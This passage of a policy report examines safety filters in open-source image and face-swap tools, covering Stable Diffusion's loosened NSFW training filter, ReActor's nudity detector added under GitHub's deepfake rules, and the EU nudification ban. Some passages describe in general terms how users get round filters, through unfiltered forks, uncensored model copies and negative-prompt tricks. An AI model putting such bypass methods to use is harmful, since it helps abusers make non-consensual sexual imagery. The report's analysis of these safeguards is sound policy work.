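| 0.90 | Dropped | Kept |
| 0.99 | Dropped | Dropped |

The change restored every image that scored between 0.1 and 0.98. Many were probably ordinary pictures of people, in swimwear for example, with scores near the bottom of that range. But the range also includes images that the classifier rated as probably explicit. Neither model card gives the number of images that either cut-off removed.

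Loosening the default in the weights took far less training than creating it, because the developers built 2.1 by training 2.0 further. They had trained the basic version of 2.0 for 1.4 million steps, each of which adjusts the weights after the model processes a batch of images. For 2.1, they continued for another 220,000 steps with the looser filter, about 14% of the new total. In the version for larger pictures, the looser filter applied to 155,000 of about 1.9 million steps, or 8%.

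The model card for Stable Diffusion 2.1 still lists the old cut-off of 0.1 under "Training Data", although the correct figure appears elsewhere on the same page. Microsoft repeats the old figure in its model catalogue. A company that checked only the "Training Data" section would believe the data had been filtered much more strictly than it was.

### What the filter caused and what it did not

*Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022), a report in The Verge, covered two unpopular changes together. The changes had different causes, but many users blamed both on deliberate removal of training data.

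The filter made the model worse at depicting people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good human figures, while images of buildings, interiors, landscapes and wildlife had improved.

The loss of artists' styles had a different cause. Many users had added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to their prompts to imitate the game artist, but the phrase stopped working in version 2.0. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, denied removing artists' work from the training data, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He attributed the change to a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Earlier versions used OpenAI's CLIP, whose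 training data included many artists and celebrities. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, trained on LAION's data, which included far fewer. An encoder trained on few pictures labelled with Rutkowski's name can't provide much information about his style.

Replacing the encoder was still Stability AI's choice. In *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits over artists and celebrities, a subject Mostaque was reportedly less keen to discuss. Mostaque said the reason was that OpenAI had never disclosed its encoder's training data. He hoped that using LAION's data would provide more control and perhaps let artists opt out later.

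Some users objected to the removal of sexual images itself as censorship, so improving how the model drew bodies could not resolve their complaints. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and one of its moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things. In *We need a 2.0 Uncensored Model from runwayml!*, posted on 26 November, ZeroCool22 (2022) asked Runway to provide an alternative, as it had with version 1.5.

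### The child-safety argument

Mostaque defended the filter as protection against child abuse. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on the chat service Discord, so one of them had to be removed. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two, even if no training picture shows both. A company cannot block requests for such images when people run the model on their own computers, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards available to it.

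404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* cites the outlet's December 2023 report that LAION-5B contained more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. This later finding strengthened the argument for filtering the dataset by giving developers a reason to do so whatever they thought about adult pornography.

Mostaque told critics that they could add sexual content back by fine-tuning the model, since adding material to a model is much easier than removing it. He compared the model to a pizza base that users could top themselves. People who want to make abusive images can also fine-tune the model, or keep using version 1.5.

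### The reversal in version 2.1

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, about two weeks after 2.0. The company wrote that it had listened to its users and made the filter less aggressive, so that it would remove fewer harmless images. It promised that the new version would render anatomy and hands better.

Stability AI also attributed the differences to more data and more training, so any improvement in human figures cannot be credited to the new cut-off alone. The company said the filter still removed adult content, but at a cut-off of 0.98 it removed only images that the classifier was almost certain were adult. Stability AI did not explain how the looser setting fitted with Mostaque's warning about combining children and sexual content in one model.

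Stability AI had defended the filter on principle but changed it to improve image quality. It directly answered only the users who wanted better images of hands, although those who opposed any filter had asked for much the same thing.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Accounts differ on how far the next major version, Stable Diffusion XL, continued the move away from strong filtering. In *Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024), the technology site Ars Technica reported that 2.1 and XL had both recovered some of the abilities lost to strong filtering. But Justin Maier, chief executive of the hosting platform Civitai, said XL had become worse at generating bodies because Stability AI had filtered out adult content.

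The argument resumed on 12 June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The company's *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* advertised realistic hands and faces, but Reddit users posted generated images of mangled limbs and distorted women lying on grass. Ars Technica asked the model for a man showing his hands and got two giant hands attached backwards, each with five fingers.

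Many users blamed the training filter. Stability AI's research paper on the model confirmed that the developers had used automatic detectors to remove explicit images before training. One user found that the model worked well when the picture contained no people, which resembles the pattern in version 2.0. Others got better bodies by listing sexual terms among the things the model should exclude, but nobody explained why this worked.

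None of this proves that the filter was responsible. Techzine, a technology news site, called the explanation speculation, and Stability AI did not answer 404 Media's questions. In its July 2024 *License Update*, the company blamed "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". An overly strict filter could cause such a shortage, but so could other flaws in how the images were chosen. The company also wrote that the model had done better than Stable Diffusion XL in most cases in its pre-release tests, but those tests missed faults that users found within hours.

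Users also objected to the licence. The model was free only for non-commercial use, and on 17 June Civitai temporarily banned it. Maier feared that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 3, and even over models trained on images it generated. A future owner of the struggling company might demand fees or removals. Civitai, the image-generation company Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI then announced the Open Model Initiative, a plan to develop image models with more permissive licences.

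Stability AI gave way on the licence in July, making commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million. In an update that month, it promised a better model but did not mention loosening the filter on sexual images. It released replacement models in October and conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the June release had not fully met its standards.

### Rules attached to later models

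Stability AI next restricted sexual content through its terms of use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, prohibits using the company's technology for sexually explicit content. The ban covers non-consensual intimate imagery and any content relating to sexual acts, including fictional scenes that depict no real person. The policy applies to people who run the weights on their own computers and forbids them to bypass built-in safeguards.

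A user who breaks the policy can lose access to Stability AI's products and services. That penalty has little effect on someone who has already downloaded the weights and works in private. It matters most to businesses and platforms, as with NVIDIA's terms for Cosmos.

The policy also showed a weakness in the 2024 settlement. Stability AI had promised never to ask people to delete their pictures or fine-tuned models as long as they followed the licence and the acceptable use policy, but the company was free to rewrite that policy, as it did a year later.

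Civitai complied at once, announcing in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove sexual images made with the affected models, which included Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. There were fewer than 6,000 such images. Civitai also withdrew 563 fine-tuned models and other add-ons from its online generator but kept them available for download. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL were exempt, so people could still use them for sexual images.

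### Whether refusing a model works as a veto

Users cannot vote on what a company removes from its training data, but they can keep using an older model, and Civitai's figures suggest that many did. The platform said the 563 withdrawn add-ons had seen "very limited use", even though they included those for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released nine months earlier. Civitai's users are not typical, since many want to make sexual images, but they also produce many of the fine-tuned models that made Stable Diffusion popular.

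The refusal had some effect. Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks in 2022, and in 2024 it rewrote a licence and replaced a model. But each concession followed complaints about quality or commercial rights as well as sexual content, so it is hard to tell how much the objection to filtering achieved by itself. Stable Diffusion XL became one of the community's standard models, and if Maier was right about it, users will accept a filtered model when it is good enough and they can fine-tune it.

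Users also need an alternative before they can refuse a new model. Runway had released version 1.5 under an irrevocable licence, so Stability AI could not withdraw it or attach new conditions when it published 2.0. Runway's page for 1.5 and Stability AI's pages for 2.0 and 2.1 have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remain.

People who do not use the software have no say in this kind of veto. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may benefit from a strict training filter but cannot support it by choosing one image model over another.

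## A face-swapping project that decided against a filter

Stability AI filtered its training data to make sexual images harder to produce. The volunteers behind one open-source face-swapping project also disapproved of sexual images made without consent, but they shipped their software with no filter. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, asked them why, and most of the volunteers' reasons would apply equally to any open-source tool.

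### The project and the interviews

The project, which the researchers do not name, makes software for creating deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. Its code comes from the first widely available face-swapping algorithm, which an anonymous user posted on Reddit. The project's original leader copied it to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and share it but requires published versions to carry the same terms.

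Unelected leaders, not a company, ran the project. They picked people who had contributed code or made high-quality deepfakes, invited them into private channels and gave them administrative rights. The leaders discussed development and moderation in those channels and had broad freedom to decide alone. More than 500 people were often online at once in the project's chat server and message board, but the study describes no way for them to vote.

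The researchers chose the project because its leaders had taken a public position on ethics and were unusually willing to discuss it. One leader posted an invitation in the chat server, and eleven people completed interviews, most about an hour long. They included developers, testers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. Their median experience was seven years of programming and two years with the project. Widder also observed discussions in the chat server and on GitHub. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and re-sorted them when new themes appeared.

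The researchers warn that people's accounts of themselves may differ from what they do, and that open-source communities vary too much for one to represent the rest. They also contrast their all-male group of interviewees with the victims of deepfakes, citing a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it showing female celebrities. Because the project's leaders helped write the interview invitation, people who disliked the project's rules may have been less likely to respond.

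### Why the leaders adopted no filter

The project's leaders discussed two protections but adopted neither. One was an image-recognition filter that would have stopped the software from making pornography. The other was a watermark, either visible or hidden in the file, that would have identified each video as a deepfake.

Several interviewees blamed the licence. One leader said that free software has no restrictions on its use, so the project could do nothing about misuse. The GPL does prevent the project from forbidding particular uses, and changing the licence would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. But an open-source licence does not stop a project from shipping a removable filter, as Hugging Face did with Diffusers.

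The leaders had also chosen the licence themselves, including the leader who regretted his lack of control. Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, therefore identify the first choice of licence as an important opportunity for developers to act responsibly. They point to the Hippocratic licence, which forbids uses that violate human rights laws. Day (2023) reports in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* that a reading group that discussed the study with Widder thought such terms might stop some misuse but would not be a complete solution. One of the project's moderators feared that giving up open-source status would drive away volunteers and kill the project. That would be a serious loss, but the project could have added a filter and remained open source.

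Other participants said that forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their computers. A filter can run entirely on the user's machine and send no data to anyone, so it doesn't have to involve surveillance. It would still override users' choices on their own computers, though letting them turn it off would largely resolve that complaint.

Many interviewees also believed that deepfake technology would spread whatever they did. One leader said that the people who had likely used the software to try to influence an election would otherwise have found another app. Later events support the general prediction. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* reports nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to make deepfake images of identifiable people, which have been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022.

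The project could not have held the technology back alone. That is an argument against shutting the project down, but the leaders were deciding whether to add a filter. The claim that their choices made no difference also conflicts with what one leader said he wanted, which was to make an impenetrable area of computer science as accessible as possible. If the project let more people make deepfakes, its design also affected how many of them could make abusive ones.

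Another defence was that the software is just a tool. One contributor said that nobody blames paint and canvas makers for an offensive picture, or Photoshop when someone uses it to put one person's face on another's body. A second participant conceded that face swapping could do more harm than Photoshop, but still thought its use should be left to each person's conscience.

The comparison is a fair argument for blaming the user, but it does not show that a toolmaker should do nothing. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, Widder replied that tools make some uses easy and others hard. His example was a gun, which a person can throw like a Frisbee but which makes a bad one. The project's leaders also banned people for asking how to make pornography, so they did not behave like paint manufacturers themselves.

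Some participants, including leaders, thought more deepfakes would do good by teaching the public to distrust video. Such distrust might reduce the harm from fake news, but a pornographic deepfake can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake.

A watermark would have helped against deception, which is a separate problem from pornography. Many creators already labelled their work because they wanted credit for its realism. One leader wished everyone would do so, but thought most deepfakes were poor enough for viewers to recognise. The leaders were steadily making them harder to recognise by working to make the results more realistic.

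### Whether a removable filter is pointless

Many participants saw no point in a filter because anyone could remove it from the source code. One disagreed, saying that people who want to make abusive pornography care about the result and have little interest in how the software works. He thought a restriction would stop many of them, though not the very good programmers.

Widder addressed this argument in the podcast, calling a removable filter a "speed bump". He argued that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women affected. The 10% figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured what a filter would have prevented in this project.

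Research on people who make sexual deepfakes supports both sides. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined guides and tutorials on a site for such videos. It identified creators' three main difficulties as software skill, access to pictures of the victim's face, and access to powerful hardware. A barrier that takes skill to remove should therefore stop some of them. But the study found that the site's members bypassed protections that developers had built into their tools.

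Only one person needs to know how to remove a filter if that person shares the unfiltered copy. People have done this with language models on a large scale. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used data from 8,608 repositories to analyze open-weight models modified to weaken their safety training. A filter's effect therefore depends largely on how easily people can find an unfiltered copy, and less on how many can program.

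One leader worried that a filter would do harm. He expected someone to fork the code and everyone to move to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators. This objection deserves more weight than the others because he compared the filter with the protection that the project's guidelines and moderators already provided.

Suppose 100 people want to use the software for abuse, and without a filter the project stops 20 of them by refusing to help. If a filter would stop 30, and the other 70 would get all the help they need from a fork, the filter would prevent ten more cases of abuse. If it would stop only ten, the project would prevent more abuse without it. A filter with many false alarms would also drive away legitimate users, some of whom might help develop the fork.

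The leaders had no figures for any of this. They also had reason to doubt that their moderation was restraining many abusers, because a rival project's GitHub page already linked to a pornographic website whose forums offered technical support. Anyone the leaders turned away could go there. They accepted that risk when they banned people, but considered a similar risk reason enough to reject a filter.

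Widder and colleagues recommend that open-source communities consider technical restrictions, but they do not claim that a filter would have worked. They also recommend that researchers study how long such restrictions last and what effect they have.

### Harm from how a system is built and how people use it

The paper places the harms of AI on a continuum. Implementation harms, such as bias in a program that predicts whether someone will reoffend, are at one end. Developers can fix them by changing the code or data without changing what the system is for. Use-based harms are at the other end, and they remain even when the software works exactly as intended. For example, making a face swap more accurate does not help a woman whose face someone has put into pornography.

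Open source handles implementation harms well, because outsiders can inspect the code and trace each change to its author. One participant recalled a closed-source face-swapping app in which the developer had hidden a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Publishing the code makes that kind of abuse easier to catch. But it also makes the tool available to everyone and creates no comparable record of how they use it. The American radio station WYSU (2026) reported the same gap for language models that people run on their own machines.

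A filter falls between the two ends because it is a change to the code that affects how people use the software. The authors stress this overlap, which participants missed when they treated misuse as solely the user's responsibility.

The project's one source of information about how people used the software was its crash logs, from which a leader sometimes learned that someone had been making pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he needed the logs to improve the software. He acknowledged that one could argue for banning such users as soon as he saw the evidence.

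### Refusing support instead

Instead of adding a filter, the leaders set rules for the parts of the project they controlled. They published a statement on the GitHub page that described the software as valuable for political commentary, art and learning about AI, and said they would not provide support for unethical uses. In a "Safe For Work" policy for the chat server, they warned that even discussing sexual content would bring an immediate ban. They also banned people who asked for help with prohibited deepfakes, often after discussing the case in private.

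One leader said refusing support was the best they could do. Refusing support is compatible with Freedom 0, because the right to run a program for any purpose does not include a right to a volunteer's time. It also had some effect while the software was hard to use. According to one participant, users had to set up a whole software environment and do much of the work by hand, so a beginner without help might give up.

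The sanction affects only people who ask for help and reveal what they want it for. The same leader admitted that people making such videos "are not going to tell us". Making the software easier to use, one of the project's main aims, also makes the sanction less effective.

The leaders banned all requests for help with pornography. One of them had no objection to pornography itself, but he did not want to investigate whether the person in each video had consented or was an adult. Some participants, unlike the leaders, thought it acceptable to make pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent, as long as nobody else saw them.

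Widder and colleagues write that these efforts had clear effects, but they relied on what participants told them, and nobody counted abusive videos before and after the rules. The claim calls for caution because NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community* found that many members of two deepfake forums expressed a commitment to lawful and ethical practice, yet most of what people made or requested there was non-consensual and pornographic. Robinson and colleagues go further and call a public statement of this kind "responsibility washing". That seems too harsh for this project, because its leaders spent time enforcing their rules.

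### Pressure from Google and GitHub

One leader remembered the public statement as a spontaneous agreement among people who already thought alike. Another said the project had published its statements in response to sanctions. After news coverage linked the project to non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results and GitHub required people to log in to see its page. Discord, which hosted the project's chat server, banned some of the project's members.

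The leaders then worked to repair the project's reputation. One of them got GitHub's help to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads, and adopted a code of conduct for contributors, which GitHub had required before it would lift the login wall. This episode shows that GitHub intervened in at least some cases, although *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* describes it as having no moderation.

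The pressure changed what outsiders could see. GitHub could check the project's page and threads, but not what people made on their own computers. The condition the leader described concerned conduct, not the software. A leader showed the same priority when asked about misuse. He said he would not feel particularly bad if someone used the software for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

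The leaders also thought the sanctions were unfair, because the rival that linked to a pornographic website had apparently faced none. Widder and colleagues were not sure the project had broken GitHub's rules, and they urged platforms to publish clear policies on downstream uses and enforce them consistently. GitHub did not adopt a specific policy on such tools until 2024.

### Later studies of developers' responsibility

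Later interviews support the study's central finding that developers feel responsible for what they build but much less for what others do with it. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). Many did not think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to act on them.

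Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, traces this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Someone who trains a model may not know how others collected the data or what customers will do with the product, and so feels responsible for neither. Company engineers reasoned in much the same way, so open-source licences cannot fully explain the attitudes in the face-swapping project.

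Several later papers reach similar conclusions about AI in general. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists the portrayal of AI as inevitable among the conditions that prevent accountability. But some of the agreement comes from papers repeating earlier findings. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, restates what Widder and Nafus found without testing it.

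The closest independent check is *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026), which reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who adapt and publish image-generation models. Seventeen did this as a hobby and two as freelancers. Participants described their models as "out of control" after release. One said he was responsible for making a model safely and users for how they used it. Another had seen pornographic images made with his model, although he objected to such uses.

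These creators were more willing to accept restrictions than the face-swapping developers. Twelve of the 19 wanted platforms to prohibit models capable of serious harm. The other seven had doubts about strict policies, mainly because they could not be sure their own models were safe. Several wanted tools to trace what people did with their models, or to block users who made unethical images. The face-swapping developers had mostly thought such control impossible or wrong. The two groups made different products in different years, so the contrast does not prove that attitudes have changed.

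Kang and colleagues also found communities that used exclusion as a sanction, but members there could be excluded for copying another creator's model or failing to give credit. One participant said that nobody serious about the work would risk it. The same communities did not strictly enforce rules against models that produce explicit and harmful images unless the harm was to a member.

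## ReActor, DeepFaceLab and GitHub's rules on deepfake tools

The volunteers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed could decide against a filter because nobody with power over their project required one. GitHub had pressed them about their conduct but took no action against the software. ReActor, another open-source face-swapping tool, also shipped without a filter until GitHub blocked it. ReActor returned with a nudity detector, so in this case a hosting platform's rules changed what users received by default.

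### Roop and its descendants

ReActor descends from roop, a program that puts a face from a single photograph into a video without training a model. According to GitLink's *Roop*, a copy of the project's README (the introductory page of a code repository), the developers had built in measures against inappropriate content such as nudity. None of the 20 command-line options listed in the README turns those measures off. Roop's lead developer eventually stopped updating the program for lack of interest and time.

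A developer with the username Gourieff made ReActor, an adaptation of roop for people who generate pictures with Stable Diffusion. GitHub listed it as a fork of an earlier roop extension and counted 243 forks of ReActor. Gourieff reversed roop's default, and in 2024 the first line of the README on GitHub advertised ReActor as a fast and simple face-swap extension "without NSFW filter". In the list of features, Gourieff wrote that the extension was for "highly developed intellectual people" who could tell good from bad and take responsibility for their actions, and that no filter would help anyone else.

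That argument is about the user's character and leaves out the person whose face the user uses. In a disclaimer in the same README, the developers promised to take preventative measures against unethical uses. They asked users to get consent from real people and label deepfakes, and required them not to harm anyone. But the software didn't check whether users complied, and Gourieff had advertised leaving out the most obvious preventative measure.

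FaceFusion took the opposite approach from the same starting point. ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, which reproduces a later ReActor README, credits the user henryruhs as one of two developers of the original roop. Henry Ruhs now develops FaceFusion, which also swaps faces on the user's own computer. The program stops when it detects sexual content. FaceFusion's *FAQ* gives the reason: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations." The maintainers later strengthened the detection.

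Another answer in the FAQ concerns InsightFace, the project whose face-swapping models all three tools rely on. InsightFace decided on ethical grounds not to release higher-resolution versions. FaceFusion's maintainers worked around that limit with a feature that improves the quality of swapped faces, even though they defended their own restriction on ethical grounds too.

### GitHub's proposal of April 2024

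In 2019, GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, an app designed to produce realistic nude pictures of women without their consent, although it did not yet have a specific rule on such software. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the project had broken GitHub's acceptable use policy, and that GitHub investigated abuse reports but did not proactively monitor what users posted.

On 18 April 2024 GitHub published *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The proposed rule would ban any project designed to use synthetic media to make non-consensual intimate imagery, misinformation or disinformation, and any project that encouraged or even suggested such a use. The proposed wording did not mention filters or defaults.

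GitHub said it acted then because many countries were holding elections that year and several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes had led American legislators to propose new laws. It did not want to restrict code too broadly, because published code has educational value even when people can abuse it. Security researchers, for example, learn to detect malicious software by reading attackers' programs. GitHub's policy on malicious software already allowed code shared for research and banned projects that were doing active harm, and it wanted to treat deepfake tools in a similar way.

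The proposal was a pull request in GitHub's public policy repository, and anyone could comment on it until 20 May. As with code, only the repository's owner, GitHub, could decide what to merge.

### What commenters objected to

Many of the comments in GitHub's public thread *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* concerned how far the rule would reach. One commenter asked whether it would ban Stable Diffusion and the programs built around it, since people often train small add-on models of a particular person and then generate intimate pictures with them. The same commenter then noticed that GitHub planned to exempt legitimate general-purpose tools, and objected instead that the rule would achieve little if it exempted Stable Diffusion, a very common way to make deepfakes.

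A GitHub employee confirmed that the rule would exempt general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion. It would affect only tools that were created specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery or disinformation, or that encouraged either. Staff would consider a project's context and how its developers described its intended use. The employee predicted that the rule would significantly limit the supply of "tools configured for harm to a mass audience".

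GitHub's reply settled the fear of a sweeping ban but did not really answer the complaint that the rule would be ineffective. GitHub assumed that a purpose-built tool attracts people who would not assemble the same thing from general parts. That is plausible, because many makers of sexual deepfakes struggle with the software, but GitHub offered no evidence of how many people the rule would stop.

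Another commenter wanted GitHub to target the finished images instead of the tools, and pointed out that a developer could market a banned tool as something else. GitHub would struggle to follow the first suggestion because it cannot see what people make on their own computers. The second point is stronger, because if a rule depends on how developers describe their work, they can at least partly comply by changing the description.

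Someone else asked about uncensored language models, which other developers have altered to refuse less, and about instructions for making them. Staff answered that the rule would generally allow both for research, but not if a project existed specifically to produce the banned material. They acknowledged grey areas and said users could appeal.

Other participants doubted that GitHub should make such judgements at all. One asked who would decide what counts as misinformation, and another thought governments should deal with the question. A third said they had reported repositories of video game cheats and been told that GitHub would do nothing. This commenter wanted GitHub either to ban everything made solely for harmful purposes or to drop the proposal, and later asked when GitHub would reply. Staff responded that they had received the feedback and were "not making any further policy changes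 at this time".

That answer appears in the thread before GitHub's announcement that the comment period had closed and the rule was in effect. GitHub mentioned no amendments, so the comments do not seem to have changed the text in 2024. They did lead to public assurances about general-purpose tools and research. GitHub did not write these into the rule, but a developer could cite them in an appeal.

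### DeepFaceLab's links

The thread also contains a dispute over DeepFaceLab, a program for making deepfake videos. According to a notice on GitHub, its owner had archived the repository on 9 November 2023, which made it read-only. People could still copy the code, but development there had stopped. In the thread, the program's author, iperov, wrote that GitHub was going to remove the repository in three days, although it had no working direct links to intimate content.

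Vice reported that DeepFaceLab's GitHub page sent people who wanted to learn the software to Mr. Deepfakes, a site known for non-consensual pornography. GitHub's support staff later asked DeepFaceLab's developer, iperov, to remove the links. iperov protested that they led only to the site's forum.

iperov also made a threat. He had spent several years on an improved method for replacing faces, and had meant to publish it so that other researchers could refer to it. Under the new policy he would supply it only to paying "VIP customers". He argued that driving developers underground would leave researchers with nothing on which to train deepfake detectors.

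GitHub's staff replied in the thread that they did not want to remove this kind of research. They wrote that they had contacted him in a spirit of cooperation and hoped he would keep the project public with a few modifications, and they offered more time if he needed it. They said that from then on they expected projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute non-consensual intimate imagery.

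iperov's point about research has some merit, since detectors need examples of the fakes they are meant to catch. But GitHub had asked him to change a page of documentation, which would not have prevented anyone from studying the code. His objection that a forum is different from the pornography next to it is weaker. Someone who followed those links for technical help would have found it in a community built around sexual deepfakes.

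More broadly, he worried that GitHub could return a year later with new demands. GitHub's 2024 request concerned only where the project sent its users, but ReActor's owner would soon have to change the program itself.

Mr. Deepfakes has since shut down, and reporters discuss its legacy in the 404 Media podcast episode *The Trump Admin's Signal Clone Was Hacked*.

### How ReActor acquired a nudity detector

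GitHub had disabled ReActor's repository by January 2025. RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI* says the original ComfyUI version was last updated on 6 January. About 1,780 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, that version.

Gourieff then published a new version on GitHub with a nudity detector to prevent its use with adult content. The README that ComfyDeploy reproduces describes this version as "based on blocked ReActor" and labels it "SFW-Friendly", meaning safe for work. In the change log for version 0.5.2, Gourieff writes that the detector is there "to not violate GitHub rules". The edition for other Stable Diffusion interfaces also returned with a detector, and SourcePulse lists it as *sd-webui-reactor-sfw*.

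Less than two years earlier, and perhaps only a few months earlier, Gourieff had been telling users that filters help nobody. The change log doesn't show any change in that view. It suggests that Gourieff accepted the detector as a condition of staying on GitHub, where many ComfyUI users look for extensions and install them through a menu.

Gourieff added the detector and changed the description at the same time, replacing the boast about having no filter with a promise of safe use. Either change could have mattered under GitHub's rule, which bans projects for what they "suggest", and the new description may have mattered more. ReActor's return therefore does not prove that GitHub would have rejected an unfiltered tool with a more careful README.

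Deep-Live-Cam, another face-swapping tool, adds to this uncertainty. It changes a person's face in live video using a single photograph, and an early listing on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, included the word "uncensored" in its description. In August 2024, about three months after the new rule took effect, Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub* reported that the tool had briefly topped GitHub's list of trending repositories. In November 2026, the Ecosyste.ms description no longer included "uncensored", and the developer was still updating the project on GitHub. It is unclear why the word disappeared, but the case is hard to reconcile with strict enforcement against every tool that advertises a lack of filters.

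### Attempts to remove the detector

The dispute then moved to ReActor's pull requests, where Gourieff defended a default that GitHub's rules had prompted. Ecosyste.ms' *gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* shows what happened to several proposals.

| Proposed change | Outcome in the list |
|---|---|
| Remove the detector and update the project's description | Closed, with no "accepted" label |
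| Change the file reactor_sfw.py | Closed and labelled "rejected" |
| Let users control the detector's threshold | Still open |
| Fix an error when the program could not find the detector | Closed and labelled "accepted" |
| Download the detector only when it is first needed | Closed and labelled "accepted" |

Gourieff accepted repairs that helped the detector run smoothly but did not accept the request to remove it. The proposed adjustable threshold could serve either purpose. It would let users loosen a detector that flags harmless pictures, but they could also set the threshold so high that the detector never blocked anything, which would effectively give ReActor an opt-out switch. The README describes no such switch.

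Several users also reported that their results came out entirely black. The titles of their reports do not show whether the cause was the detector, a graphics card or a faulty installation. If the detector caused even some of the black results, legitimate users had the same complaint about it as about the image filter in Diffusers.

Anyone who wanted the old behaviour did not need Gourieff's approval, because many people had already downloaded the original and unfiltered copies have remained available outside GitHub. Similarly, after Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

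GitHub therefore changed the default for people who install ReActor from its usual source, but the unfiltered version still exists. Nobody has measured how much abuse the change prevents.

### The rule today

GitHub has since rewritten the rule, but it still bans projects that are designed for, encourage, or suggest prohibited uses. The current text covers large language models as well as other tools for synthetic media. It lists three kinds of output: sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, and sexually explicit media of people without their consent. The list omits misinformation and disinformation, which were the subject of half of the 2024 proposal.

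The current text also describes how GitHub reaches a decision. It examines a project in context and may consider:

- how the project is configured
- how its developers market it
- what the README and other documentation contain
- which external sites it links to
- what kind of support the maintainers provide
- any other facts that make a prohibited use more likely

GitHub's rule covers "how a project is configured," which includes its safety defaults. If a face-swapping tool ships with its filter off, or without one, GitHub can count that as evidence against it. The rule does not require a filter, though, and to find a violation GitHub would still have to conclude that the project was designed for a prohibited use or encouraged it. Both the configuration and the marketing of ReActor's 2024 version would have counted against it, whereas DeepFaceLab's problem was its links.

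The factor about support also matters for volunteers like those in the interview study, who shipped no filter but refused to help anyone make pornography. Under the current wording, that refusal should count in their favour, though it had no such formal weight when they began refusing.

Some of these changes address criticisms from 2024. The list of factors makes the rule less vague, and dropping misinformation means GitHub doesn't have to judge what is true. The commenters may not have caused either change, since staff had already told them in 2024 that enforcement would depend on context, and GitHub could also draw on two more years of experience and new legislation. Developers can now predict GitHub's decisions somewhat better, but the last item on the list still leaves GitHub considerable discretion.

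### The EU ban on nudification apps

A developer can avoid GitHub's rule by keeping a tool off GitHub, but new prohibitions in the EU's AI Act also began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They cover systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

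The ban was a late addition to a law that was mainly about simplifying the Act. It was absent from the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states, added it in March 2026, and the Parliament put forward its own version at the same time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gives the final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The digital-rights network EDRi accepted that the harms were real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) called the prohibitions rushed and argued that the Act already had a proper process for reviewing its list of banned practices.

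The legislators chose to regulate the tools as well as the people who misuse them. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that the law could not enforce human behaviour, so "we are going against the technology itself."

### Whether missing safeguards break the law

A missing safeguard can put a provider in breach, but only in combination with other conditions. A provider is whoever develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. The amended wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. It has the following consequences for a provider:

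| The system | Is the provider in breach? |
|---|---|
| Its intended purpose is to make the prohibited material | Yes |
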